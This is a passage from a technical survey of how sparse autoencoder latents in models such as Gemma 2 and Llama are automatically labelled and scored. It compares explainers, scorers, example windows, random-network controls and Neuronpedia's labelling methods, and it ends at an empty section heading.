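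Going from 10 examples to 40 helps about as much as replacing the strongest examples with mixed ones, and going from 40 to 60 gives no further improvement. The 30 additional examples add 960 tokens per latent. At the roughly $0.34 per million tokens implied by the paper's scoring prices, they would cost about $330 per million latents, or $7,000 for all of Llama Scope, which is small compared with the cost of scoring.

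The activation strengths may add so little because the brackets already mark the right tokens for the explainer. All of these results come from one explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model. Newer models handle long prompts and reasoning much better, so the results most likely to have changed are the limit at 40 examples and the failure of step-by-step reasoning.

### Why short windows hide some latents

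Paulo and colleagues think short examples are good enough for most latents, and the median scores for 16, 32 and 64 tokens seem to support this. But a median might barely change even if short examples worked poorly for a minority of latents that depend on long passages.

A latent may fire on a token because of text hundreds of tokens earlier. Suppose a latent fires on a character's name only if an earlier chapter made that character a suspect. The explainer would see 40 short passages, each with a name in brackets, and would probably label the latent "names of people". That label might do well on fuzzing, because the correctly marked tokens are names. A 64-token window would be no better, since it would still leave out the earlier chapter and add more irrelevant words.

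Much longer windows would not fully solve the problem either, because EleutherAI ran Gemma on separate chunks of 256 tokens. The earlier chapter was never in the model's context, so the latent might not have fired at all. Finding such latents requires collecting activations on longer chunks as well as putting longer examples in the prompt.

EleutherAI's 32-token windows also include tokens that cannot have caused the activation. Gemma processes text from left to right, so tokens after the active one have no effect on it. If the active token comes fifth, the explainer sees only four earlier tokens that could have contributed. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* avoids this by using the active token and up to 32 tokens before it. The drawback is that this leaves out later tokens, which can help explain output latents because they show what tends to come next.

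### The source of the text

Paulo and colleagues compared examples from RedPajama-v2, the web text in their main run, with examples from the Pile, which is closer to the dictionaries' training data. The median detection score was 0.76 with the Pile and 0.74 with RedPajama, and the embedding scores were 0.69 and 0.67. The larger benefit of using the Pile was that more latents had enough examples. On RedPajama, 30% of the latents fired fewer than 200 times, compared with 15% on the Pile.

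A latent's score can change a lot between text sources even when the average barely moves. Van der Ben and colleagues tested Pythia and Apertus latents on text from the Pile, Wikipedia, GitHub and C4, a collection of web text. The mean detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688, but consistent differences between latents explained only 15% of the variation in detection scores across these sources in Pythia, and 41% in Apertus. Some change is expected, since a latent for programming syntax will behave differently on GitHub and Wikipedia. But the ranking changed even between the Pile and C4, which are both general collections. The ten latents with the best simulation scores on the Pile overlapped with the ten best on C4 less than chance would predict.

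Redrawing the examples from a single source had a similar effect. The ten latents with the best detection or simulation scores in one draw were among the ten best in another at a rate at or barely above chance. The wording of the labels stayed similar throughout, which suggests that much of the instability came from the test texts rather than the labels. A pipeline that chooses between two labels for a latent should therefore test both on the same texts, because otherwise one label may score higher only because its texts were easier.

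### Contrasting examples

Activating examples alone don't show the limits of what a latent responds to. Parkhamchuk and Payne describe a latent that responds to recorded evidence. If many of its activating texts mention a video, "references to videos" will look like a good label. But if a sentence about a music video does not activate the latent, that label is too broad. Texts like this, which nearly fit the concept but do not activate the latent, are contrasting examples.

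Random texts are rarely useful as non-activating examples. According to Paulo and colleagues, most latents are active in less than 0.1% of the text sample, so a random text usually has nothing to do with the latent's concept. A pipeline can instead select non-activating texts that resemble the activating ones in meaning, as delphi's newer option does, or texts that activate a latent with a similar direction. A language model can also write new examples. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent did this, and sometimes wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in the element being tested. The first two methods suit large runs better because they use stored texts and activations, while every new sentence has to be run through Gemma.

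*Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) uses a similarity search to find close negative sentences to prove labels wrong. Ma et al. argue that existing labels tend to be too broad and to overlook latents with several meanings. They therefore divide each label into structured components, and their explainer revises it repeatedly using a tree-based method. They report that the close negatives reveal biases in earlier methods, and that the format and the new explainer improve the labels. Because they attribute the improvement to the format and the explainer, it is not direct evidence for showing contrasting examples to an ordinary explainer. However, a label with several components would suit a latent like "buff", which fires on unrelated words.

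Parkhamchuk and Payne gave their agent contrasting examples along with strong, random and weaker ones, and it still scored slightly below delphi on average. It did better on some individual latents. For one, delphi's label named the preposition "on", while the agent correctly found that the latent responds to nouns related to television. Average scores are a poor test of whether contrasting examples help if the non-activating test texts are random. Few random texts mention video of any kind, so a scorer can reject nearly all of them with either a broad label about video or a more precise one.

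The possible gain from better examples is limited. Parkhamchuk and Payne checked 50 delphi labels by hand and rejected seven for being too broad or too narrow. They rejected another seven because they were for output latents, and more activating or contrasting texts may not help with those. EleutherAI has experimented with giving the explainer a prompt that includes the output tokens a latent promotes, which addresses that problem more directly.

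### Choices for a run over millions of latents

For a large run, the best-supported choice is to show the explainer about 40 examples of 32 tokens each, spread evenly over the activation deciles, with activation strengths included, and not to ask for step-by-step reasoning. The text should resemble the dictionary's training data, mainly so that more latents fire often enough to label. Ending each example at the active token takes no extra compute and gives the explainer more of the relevant context, though it may make output latents harder to recognise.

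If the run also scores its labels, it can write second labels for the lowest-scoring latents from their strongest examples. This would have given both of Paulo and colleagues' latents the better of their two labels. "Buffer" would have kept its label from mixed examples, and "leftover food", with a detection score of 0.54, would have got a new one. The lowest-scoring quarter of Llama Scope would need about 5.2 million second labels. At $0.34 per million tokens, the examples in the prompts alone would cost about $2,300, and testing the new labels by detection with 100 texts each would cost about $31,000.

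The argument for showing the explainer contrasting examples is based more on logic than on measured gains. A sensible test before a full run would be to label a few hundred latents with and without them, then compare the two sets of labels on near-miss texts, because both sets would probably score the same on random texts.

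## Whether different models and people give the same label

Most of the labels discussed so far came from one explainer, Llama 3.1 70B. A different model or a person might have written labels that scored differently, or labels that scored the same but meant something else. For example, the latent that fires on "hot cakes", "Croesus" and "socks" could be labelled "idioms" or "exaggerated comparisons". Both labels would fit many of its activating texts and very few random ones, so their detection scores could be close. But a search for idioms would find the latent only under the first label.

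### Scores by explainer

Paulo and colleagues compared labels from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two sizes of Llama 3.1 and a person. The person labelled 100 latents, and the simulation scores also cover only 100. These are the medians:

| Explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Llama 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
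| Llama 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| Human | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Random label | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | −0.02 |

Labels from Claude, Llama 70B and the person score within 0.01 of one another on fuzzing and detection. Labels from Llama 8B score 0.04 to 0.06 lower, but that is still more than three quarters of the way from a random label's score to the best score.

Paulo and colleagues conclude that the benefit of a larger explainer levels off, but they had not optimised the prompt for Claude. Tests against random texts may also be so easy that good and very good labels score about the same.

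The person had a clear lead only on simulation, scoring 0.36 against 0.29 for Llama 70B, perhaps because they identified the exact tokens more precisely. One person and 100 latents are too few to be sure.

EleutherAI's 2024 blog post describes an even smaller comparison, in which one of the researchers labelled 35 GPT-2 latents and the models labelled 350. The post concludes that models and people find similar explanations, but its evidence is again a comparison of scores. It also warns that people do not always write labels to score well on detection and fuzzing, and that the labels they consider good might need a different test.

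### Scores by scorer

The choice of scorer shifts the medians about as much as the choice of explainer. When Paulo and colleagues kept the labels fixed and changed the scorer from Llama 70B to Claude, the median stayed at 0.76 on fuzzing, fell from 0.74 to 0.72 on detection, and rose from 0.29 to 0.33 on simulation. With Llama 8B as the scorer, the medians were 0.70 on fuzzing, 0.70 on detection, and 0.26 on simulation.

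The paper reports exactly the same fuzzing and detection medians and quartiles for Llama 8B as a scorer and as an explainer. That would be a strange coincidence, so one set may be a copying error. It is still believable that Llama 8B gives lower scores than larger scorers, because EleutherAI had already found that smaller scorers gave lower scores to the same labels.

Scorer models are more consistent in how they rank labels than in the scores they give. EleutherAI found that scores correlated across model sizes, and suggested that a calibration curve could convert one scorer's results into another's. *C²R* (2026), a paper on a training method for dictionaries, found a similar pattern with newer models. Scores from GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 had a correlation above 0.81 for every type of dictionary tested. Detection scores of 0.70 in one paper and 0.74 in another may therefore differ only because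 the papers used different scorers.

### When one model writes and scores the labels

In EleutherAI's main run, Llama 3.1 70B scored its own labels. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), which introduced Gemma Scope's type of autoencoder, also used one model to write and score the labels. Gemini Flash wrote each label from a set of texts and then predicted the latent's activations on those same texts. It did not see the true activations when predicting, but a label that described only those texts could still have scored well.

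Detection checks each answer against the latent's true activations, so a model favouring its own writing is less of a risk than when it simply grades a label, as GPT-4o did for a sample of Llama Scope latents. The greater risk is that the explainer and the scorer interpret words in the same way. A model that uses "progression" in an unusually wide sense when it writes a label may read the word in that sense when it scores the label. The label will then work better for that model than for a person searching a catalogue.

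*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, from November 2026, avoids this by having Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral Small score each other's labels. The researchers trained their own dictionaries on eight language models and tested 100 randomly chosen latents from each. The score is an AUROC, so guessing would give about 0.5. The near-miss texts in the table activate a latent with a similar direction instead. The figures are averages over the eight models, calculated from the paper's results.

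| Pairing | Random non-activating texts | Near-miss texts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen writes, Mistral scores | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Mistral writes, Qwen scores | 0.76 | 0.68 |

On random texts, the labels written by Qwen scored higher in all eight models, by 0.02 to 0.06. Either Qwen wrote better labels or Mistral was the better scorer, and the design cannot separate these explanations. On near-miss texts, the difference disappeared. These harder texts lowered the scores by about 0.1, much more than swapping the two models did.

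The pairings' scores differed more on unusual latents. The paper is mainly about the latents whose removal damages a language model most, and in GPT-2 these averaged 0.47 when Qwen wrote the labels and 0.67 when Mistral did. In all eight models, the paper's new training method moved the scores of such latents in the same direction with both pairings, but the size of the change varied. In GPT-2 the improvement was 0.26 with one pairing and 0.05 with the other. Testing with a single explainer and scorer may therefore show correctly whether a method raises scores but not by how much.

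Neither model scored its own labels, so the experiment does not measure how much self-scoring inflates results. That would require testing all four pairings of Qwen and Mistral as labeller and scorer on the same latents. The comparison by Paulo and colleagues suggests that the effect is small for detection and fuzzing. Their standard scorer was Llama 70B, and labels from Claude and the person scored about as well as Llama's own.

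### Whether scores match human judgement

Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate labels directly. The raters saw a label with a text and chose one of four answers: the label is unrelated to the text, is vaguely related, is incomplete but present in the text, or describes the activation of the tokens. The study covered 81 labels and 700 texts, with at least five texts per label, and averaged the ratings for each label. The Spearman correlations between these averages and the automatic scores were:

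| Score | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
| Simulation | 0.60 |
| Detection | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | 0.34 |
| Embedding | 0.32 |

With only 81 labels, each correlation could easily be off by 0.1 or more, so fuzzing's lead over simulation and detection may be due to chance. The gap between these three and the other two is more convincing. The top rating also mentions token activation, which favours the scores that test tokens.

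Human ratings, like the scores, tend to be too high for broad labels. A label like "the word 'stop'" fits every activating text, so a rater who judges it against those texts one at a time has no reason to mark it down. A high correlation with human ratings is therefore weak evidence that a score detects overly broad labels.

People seem to agree about whether a description is plausible. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two people independently rated the descriptions of 40 latents on a five-point scale. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.865 and were within one point for 37 of the latents. When a score of at least 4 counted as good, the automatic score matched one person's rating on 38 latents and the other's on 37.

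They agreed less when they had to classify the relationship between a latent's descriptions as equivalent, shifted or broken. They chose the same answer for 28 of 40 latents (70%). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.576, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. This kappa implies that chance alone would have produced about 29% agreement.

In *C²R*, three people repeated both the explaining and the scoring on 30 latents from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and each made 450 predictions about activations. GPT-5-mini matched them 97.3% of the time, but the correlation between the human and automatic scores was only 0.74. The correlation is the better guide to whether people and GPT-5-mini would rank latents alike, because a high match rate is easy to reach when most texts are clear cases.

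Rajamanoharan and colleagues collected 405 human judgements of latents from Gemma 2 9B. Five raters decided whether each latent had mostly one meaning, answering "Yes", "Maybe" or "No", and wrote a short explanation where they could. Both their answers and Gemini Flash's simulation scores were similar across three types of autoencoder. This supports using automatic scores to compare whole dictionaries, but it is weaker evidence about individual latents, since each of the 81 dictionaries received only five judgements.

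### Whether the labels mean the same thing

Few studies compare the content of labels directly. Van der Ben and colleagues had Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini label the same latents and measured how similar the labels were, using the cosine similarity of their embeddings. They did the same for other changes to the pipeline:

| What changed | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Wording only (paraphrases) | 0.94 | 0.95 |
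| Sample of activating examples | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Explainer | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Source of the text | 0.84 | 0.82 |

Changing the explainer altered the labels more than redrawing the examples did, and about as much as changing the source of the text. The absolute similarity scores make the labels look more alike than they are. The embedding model belongs to the E5 family, which tends to give even unrelated texts a similarity of 0.7 or more, so a score of 0.85 falls well short of identical meaning. A single word can also change what a label covers while barely changing its embedding.

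Changing the explainer affected detection scores less than fuzzing scores. Differences between latents that persisted across explainers accounted for 75% of the variation in detection scores in Pythia and 85% in Apertus, compared with 30% and 13% for fuzzing. Gemini Flash scored all the labels, including its own.

Similar labels can also get different simulation scores. For latent 2208, van der Ben and colleagues obtained five almost identical labels from five draws of examples, with an average similarity of 0.96. The simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while the detection score was 0.65 for all five.

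People can also describe the same kind of latent differently depending on their training. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that crowdworkers often chose a topic, such as "text about politics", and overlooked grammatical patterns, such as plural nouns. Experts on the same project used "plural nouns" more than any other label, applying it to 101 of the 722 latents they labelled in Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M, according to *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026).

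The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82% of the latents shared a label with at least one other. Labels this short make agreement easy, but two experts could both write "plural nouns" without having identified what distinguishes one of the 101 latents with that label from the rest.

*SAEExplainer* (2026) trains a model to label latents and tests it on 2,000 latents from layer 15 of Llama Scope, checking whether latents with very different directions get similar labels. In the paper's examples, the trained model writes specific labels for such latents, while the existing labels on Neuronpedia tend to be broader. A researcher searching the same dictionary would therefore get different results depending on which set of labels they used.

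### Bad labels and bad latents

When a label fails, the explainer may have described a clear latent badly, or the latent may have no single meaning to describe. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses four measures to tell these cases apart.

Clarity tests whether the label is precise enough for a language model to write texts that activate the latent. The method pairs each new text with random texts. If the new text activates the latent more strongly in a share p of the pairs, clarity is |2p − 1|, so p = 0.8 gives a clarity of 0.6. Responsiveness applies the same formula to existing texts. A model rates how strongly each text expresses the concept, and the method compares texts that clearly express it with texts that do not.

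Purity measures whether strong activations occur only on texts that express the concept. It is the average precision, Σ(rⱼ − rⱼ₋₁)pⱼ, where pⱼ is the share of texts with activations above threshold j that express the concept, and rⱼ is the share of texts expressing the concept that have activations above j. The last measure, faithfulness, tests whether changing the latent's activation makes the language model write more about the concept.

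The measures can help show whether a fault lies in the label or the latent. Latent 128 fires on the expression "under someone's belt", but its label is just "belt". Clarity is low because new texts about belts do not reliably activate the latent. Responsiveness and purity are high because the existing texts that activate it do contain the word. A better label would solve the problem. Latent 7657 has a label that captures its main concept, but purity is low because the latent also fires strongly on unrelated texts, so Puri and colleagues attribute the fault to the latent.

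Puri and colleagues consider a latent with several unrelated meanings well described if the label covers all of them. A low purity score may therefore result from a label that leaves out some meanings, rather than from a problem with the latent.

The method also finds differences between explainers that detection scores may miss. These are the averages for 1,000 latents from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B:

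| Explainer | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

Larger models generally wrote better labels, but GPT-4o mini both wrote labels and evaluated them. Its labels tied with those from Llama 3.3 70B on responsiveness and purity and scored higher only on clarity, which was tested by having GPT-4o mini write new texts from the labels. A model may write better texts from its own labels, so part of that lead could come from GPT-4o mini evaluating itself.

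The ratings behind responsiveness and purity also depend on the model. GPT-4o mini agreed with GPT-4o on 93% of the texts that GPT-4o rated as not expressing the concept, 79% of those it rated as clearly expressing it, and 45% of those it rated as partial cases. The method discards partial cases, but two raters will often discard different texts.

Many of the failures in this dictionary seem to come from the labels. Puri and colleagues found a group of latents with low clarity but moderate to high responsiveness and purity, the same pattern as the "belt" latent. When they replaced Neuronpedia's labels with their own, average clarity rose from 0.43 to 0.57 and purity from 0.60 to 0.69. The latents had not changed, so at least that much of the shortfall came from the old labels.

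## What a good score proves

Guessing gives a detection or fuzzing score of about 0.5, so a label that scores 0.75 probably contains some information about its latent. To find out how much, researchers compare its score with scores obtained when the labels, the dictionary or the language model is random.

### Random labels and random dictionaries

The random labels that scored 0.51 in the tests by Paulo and colleagues were real labels for other latents in Gemma 2 9B. In the same tests, labels for the latents of a dictionary with random weights had median scores of 0.55 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, perhaps because even a random direction responds to some words more than others. The middle half of their detection scores ran from 0.50 to 0.59, compared with 0.63 to 0.85 for the trained dictionary.

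A score of 0.75 is therefore well above what an untrained dictionary usually produces. But both controls used the fully trained Gemma, so they don't test whether a high score depends on anything the language model has learned.

### Trained dictionaries on random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries normally, but on networks with random weights. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One random version of each model kept the weights it had before training. Two others had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and one of these kept the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input). As a further control, they fed the trained model fresh noise in place of each token's embedding.

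EleutherAI's pipeline labelled and scored 100 latents per dictionary. In Pythia-6.9B, the fuzzing results for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control stayed close to chance. Detection results were similar. The random networks scored lower than the trained ones in the smallest models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Heap and colleagues conclude that high average label scores do not show that a dictionary has found anything the network learned. They do not claim that dictionaries for trained networks find nothing more than dictionaries for random ones.

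One possible explanation is that a random network still treats the same word the same way every time. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where z is a sparse list of what is present in the text and D holds a direction for each item. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which changes the directions but leaves the sparse list intact, and a dictionary can recover that list. The noise control removes this consistency because a word no longer has a fixed vector.

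Defenders of dictionaries reply that latents from random networks mostly track single tokens, which are easy to label. In an untrained Pythia-6.9B, for example, one latent in layer 4 fires on the word "papers", and its label describes that word. The measurements by Heap and colleagues support the reply. They calculated the entropy of each latent's activity over tokens,

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

where pₜ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token t in its strongest examples. H is zero for a latent that fires on only one token. In trained networks the average rose with depth, while in random networks it tended to be lower and the latents did not become more complex in later layers. High scores in the random networks went with low entropy. The trained network also had latents that fired on many different tokens and still scored well, and these are the ones that a random network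 does not seem to reproduce.

A comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* summarises replies from several interpretability researchers, who accepted the result but attributed part of it to the labelling pipeline. *SAEBench* (2025) compared dictionaries from trained and random versions of Pythia-1B using tests with known answers. The trained model's dictionaries did much better on most tests, especially sparse probing, which checks whether a few latents can predict a property such as a text's sentiment. The random model's dictionaries did better on one test.

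The random-network result weakens claims about what a model has learned more than it weakens a catalogue. The "papers" label is correct, and a search for "papers" should find the latent. But we learn little about Pythia from it that we couldn't learn from a list of the model's vocabulary.

### Partly random dictionaries on trained models

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used trained language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, but trained dictionaries on them with some parts kept at, or close to, their random starting values. GPT-4o mini labelled 200 latents per dictionary, using up to 15 of the strongest examples for each, then tested each label on 50 active and 50 random inactive texts.

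In the highest-scoring version, each latent's decoder direction could move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting direction had to stay at 0.8 or more. In a single training run, the labels scored 0.88 on average, compared with 0.90 for a normal dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues argue that such a dictionary has almost no chance of containing the true direction of a given concept, so the metric can't show that a dictionary has found meaningful directions.

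However, the restriction still allows a direction to change substantially. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction at right angles to that point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Training could also freely change the encoder, which determines when a latent fires, and this is what a label describes.

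Freezing the encoder is a more direct test of labels. With the encoder frozen at random directions, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7, so learning when to fire clearly matters. That share is still high for random directions, and higher than expected from the scores for Gemma 2 9B's random dictionary. The difference may come from the firing thresholds, which could still be learned, or from the different labelling procedure.

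| Control | Language model | Dictionary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels (Paulo and colleagues) | Trained | Trained | Median 0.51 |
| Random dictionary (Paulo and colleagues) | Trained | Random | Median 0.54 to 0.55 |
| Random network (Heap and colleagues) | Random | Trained | Close to the trained network in larger models |
| Decoder kept near random start (Korznikov and colleagues) | Trained | Partly restricted | Mean 0.88, against 0.90 |
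| Random encoder (Korznikov and colleagues) | Trained | Partly random | About 30% of latents above 0.7 |

The restricted dictionaries also came close to normal ones on tests that don't use labels, but the normal ones were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on editing a model's factual answers. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not a rejection of sparse autoencoders.

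### Why rare latents make scores misleading

The main detection tests use equal numbers of active and inactive texts, whereas in ordinary text a latent is nearly always off. Suppose a label lets a scorer judge 74% of active texts and 74% of inactive texts correctly, which gives the median detection score for Gemma 2 9B. Suppose also that the latent fires in one text in 1,000. In a million texts, the scorer would produce these results:

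| | Number of texts | Texts the scorer flags |
|---|---|---|
| Latent active | 1,000 | 740 |
| Latent inactive | 999,000 | 259,740 |

Only 740 of the 260,480 flagged texts activate the latent, or about 0.3%. The general formula for this share, called precision, is

precision = πs / (πs + (1 − π)(1 − c))

where π is the share of all texts that activate the latent, s is the share of active texts the scorer accepts, and c is the share of inactive texts it rejects. A balanced test sets π to 0.5, which gives a precision of 74% for the same scorer. If the latent fires in one text in 10,000, precision falls to about 0.03%.

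A single score also doesn't show which kind of mistake the scorer makes. A scorer that accepts 50% of active texts and rejects 98% of inactive ones has a detection score of 0.74, the same as one that gets 74% of each right. But when one text in 1,000 is active, its precision is 2.4%, more than eight times higher than the other scorer's. Publishing the two rates separately would show the difference without any extra scoring.

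Even a perfect score leaves a lot of uncertainty. A scorer that rejects all 100 inactive texts could still wrongly flag up to about 3% of inactive texts in general, at the 95% confidence level. If the latent fires in one text in 1,000, about 97% of the texts flagged at that error rate would be false alarms.

A researcher can still find where a latent fires directly, by running the dictionary. The problem arises when someone assumes from the label that any text about idioms will activate the latent labelled "idioms".

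### What near-miss texts reveal

Testing a label on random texts seldom reveals that it is too broad, as the "stop" example showed. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) calls the result an "illusion" of interpretability. As a partial remedy, it describes latents with word patterns instead of sentences. A program can check these patterns with little compute, but they can express much less than sentences.

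Near-miss texts are a harder test, and they lowered the average AUROC in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* by about 0.1. The largest drop for randomly chosen latents was in its Gemma 2 9B dictionary, from 0.833 to 0.675, nearly half of the labels' advantage over chance. Wider dictionaries probably contain closer neighbours, so their labels' scores may drop more.

A label can fail on near misses even when a person would consider it reasonable. Suppose a latent fires on city names but not on "Paris", because a more specific latent fires there instead, an effect called absorption. A text about Paris would then count against the label "cities". *DECODE* points out that tests of one latent at a time miss absorption, since each latent looks consistent on its own.

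*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* proposes a score that tests each label only against similar latents. The method finds the latents that fire on the most similar sets of texts, pairs a text that activates the labelled latent with one that activates a neighbour instead, and asks a language model how well the label fits each. The score is the share of pairs in which the label fits the labelled latent's text better, so a label that fits both latents equally well gains nothing. An option that takes less compute is to divide a label's detection score by the number of latents that share it. For "plural nouns", which experts gave to 101 latents, a score of 0.90 would become 0.009. That penalty is harsh if the label is accurate for all 101, but it reflects how little the label helps to distinguish them.

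Puri and colleagues measure clarity using new texts written from a label, and such texts can also expose a bad label. *SAEExplainer* tried this on a latent that Neuronpedia labelled as web development instructions, and none of the texts activated it. The paper's own label named the programming language Dart, and texts written from that label activated the latent strongly. A second latent had a label about third-person singular verbs but responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

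A latent with a high label score can still fail to activate on new texts similar to those that normally activate it. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tests for this by generating texts that resemble a latent's activating examples. Eight latents had label scores above 0.9, but none of their new texts activated them. In three of these cases the cause may have been the test itself, because the new texts began immediately with the words meant to activate the latent. Other latents had label scores of 0.6 or less but activated reliably on new texts, and most of these looked interpretable.

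### Testing latents without labels

Paulo and Belrose's *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* describes label-free methods that test whether a judge can recognise a latent's pattern from examples alone.

In Paulo and Belrose's main method, intruder detection, a judge sees five short texts and has to pick the odd one out. Four activate the latent at a similar strength, and the fifth activates other latents but not this one. Brackets mark the active tokens in the four texts and random tokens in the fifth. Guessing would give 20% accuracy. Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves on 56 latents from SmolLM2, a small model with 135 million parameters. They averaged 65% overall and 78% on the strongest activations. Their accuracy was above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven.

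Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a correlation of 0.84 with human scores, although it tended to rate latents as less interpretable than humans did. Llama 3.1 8B reached only 27% and had a correlation of 0.64, so the test still needs a capable model.

A faster method, example embedding scoring, uses a small embedding model to check whether a new activating text is closer to other activating texts than to inactive ones, and whether a new inactive text is closer to the inactive ones. Its scores had a correlation of 0.48 with human intruder scores. Paulo and Belrose suspect that it scores latents too low because the embedding model gives too little weight to the marked tokens.

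Human intruder scores correlated at 0.69 with fuzzing scores and 0.50 with detection scores, so intruder tests and label scores can disagree about a latent. If people can spot the intruder but the label scores badly, the explainer probably missed a real pattern. If both scores are low, the latent itself may have no clear pattern. Intruder detection and fuzzing both mark individual tokens, so detection's lower correlation does not make it a worse test than fuzzing.

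The method also shows that the pattern a latent responds to can change with activation strength. When Llama 3.1 70B saw four of a latent's strongest examples and one of its weakest, it picked out the weak one 51% of the time. All five texts activated the latent, so if its meaning were the same at every strength, the model should have picked the weak one about 20% of the time, by chance.

Intruder detection would not solve the random-network problem. A latent that fires only on "papers" would make the intruder very easy to find, even in a network that had learned nothing.

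### How to use a label that scores 0.75

A score of 0.75 on 200 test texts has a margin of error of about 0.06 from the choice of texts alone. Even at the bottom of that range, the label does better than most labels from an untrained dictionary, so the latent is worth shortlisting when searching for a concept. But the score is a poor reason to prefer the latent to a neighbour that scores 0.70, or to assume that most texts matching the label will activate it.

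Testing a label further takes little work for a single latent. A researcher can write a dozen sentences that fit the label and a dozen that narrowly miss it, then run them through the model and the dictionary. If the near misses also activate the latent, the label is too narrow. If many of the matching sentences don't activate it, the label is too broad or wrong. To claim that the model learned the concept in training, the researcher would also need to show that a version of the network with random weights has no equivalent latent.

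## The labels on Neuronpedia's Gemma Scope pages

Most researchers see these labels on Neuronpedia, often without a score, so they have to judge a label from the rest of the latent's page.

### What a latent's page shows

Latent 11515 in layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B belongs to the residual-stream dictionary with 16,384 latents. Neuronpedia lists three labels for it, each with the method and the model that produced it:

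| Model | Method | Label |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | oai_token-act-pair | references to labels and labeling in content |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | np_acts-logits-general | "label" |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | np_acts-logits-general | label and labels |

All three concern labels, but the first describes a topic, while the other two describe the word itself. The first would therefore also fit a text about name tags that never uses the word.

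Below the labels come the ten output tokens that the latent promotes most and the ten it suppresses most. The usual way to calculate these values is to take the dot product of the latent's decoder direction, d, with the vector u_t that the model uses to score token t as the next token:

effect on t = d · u_t

The highest value for latent 11515 is 0.98, for "labels". The list also includes "lbl" and "UILabel", which are names from computer code, so the latent seems to concern the word in programming as well as in prose. The suppressed tokens have no obvious pattern. This calculation leaves out what later layers do with the latent's output, an omission that matters more for a latent in layer 5 than for one in layer 22.

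The page also has a section for activating texts, which shows the latent's activation on each token. For this dictionary, the texts come from 36,864 excerpts of the Pile, each 128 tokens long, or about 4.7 million tokens. The latent is active on 0.082% of tokens, which would be about 3,900 tokens in a sample of that size. Neuronpedia used about 3.1 million tokens for Llama Scope and about 122 million tokens of chat conversations for the chat versions of Gemma 3. A latent that fires once per million tokens would have about three activating examples in Llama Scope, too few for a reliable label.

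Visitors can type a sentence to see whether the latent fires, or steer the model by changing the latent's activation while the model writes. They can also request a new label, so a latent may have several labels simply because it has had more visitors. Lin (2025), in *New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast*, added GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the models available for labelling.

### The method adapted from OpenAI

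Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* is OpenAI's method for GPT-2 neurons, which Johnny Lin modified to work with newer models. The explainer gets a list of tokens, one per line, each followed by a tab and the latent's activation on that token. For a latent that fires on idioms, the list might show "hot" with an activation of 8, then "cakes" with 0. The list includes the words that follow a strong activation, but nothing directs the explainer to them. The list leaves out the tokens that the latent promotes.

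Different labelling models can give the same latent completely different labels. Three OpenAI models labelled latent 3553 in a dictionary outside the suites, for the original Gemma 2B. GPT-4o mini wrote a label about economic agreements or negotiations, GPT-4o wrote "names of places or locations", and GPT-4 Turbo wrote a longer label about locations and proper nouns. All three labels are displayed with the same excerpt, a reference to the journal *Science of the Total Environment*, but none of them mentions journals or references.

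In May 2025 Neuronpedia tried adding the promoted tokens to this method and asking for shorter answers. Neuronpedia's *np_token-act-pair-logits* lists 20 labels from that version, all for the layer 16 transcoder of Gemma 2 2B. Five of them, including "unclear" and "gibberish/randomness", identify more or less no pattern, though visitors can at least see from a label like "unclear" that they shouldn't rely on it. The 20 latents all come from the end of the dictionary, so these labels can't be used to estimate the share of such labels in the whole dictionary.

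### "Say 8" and "cities"

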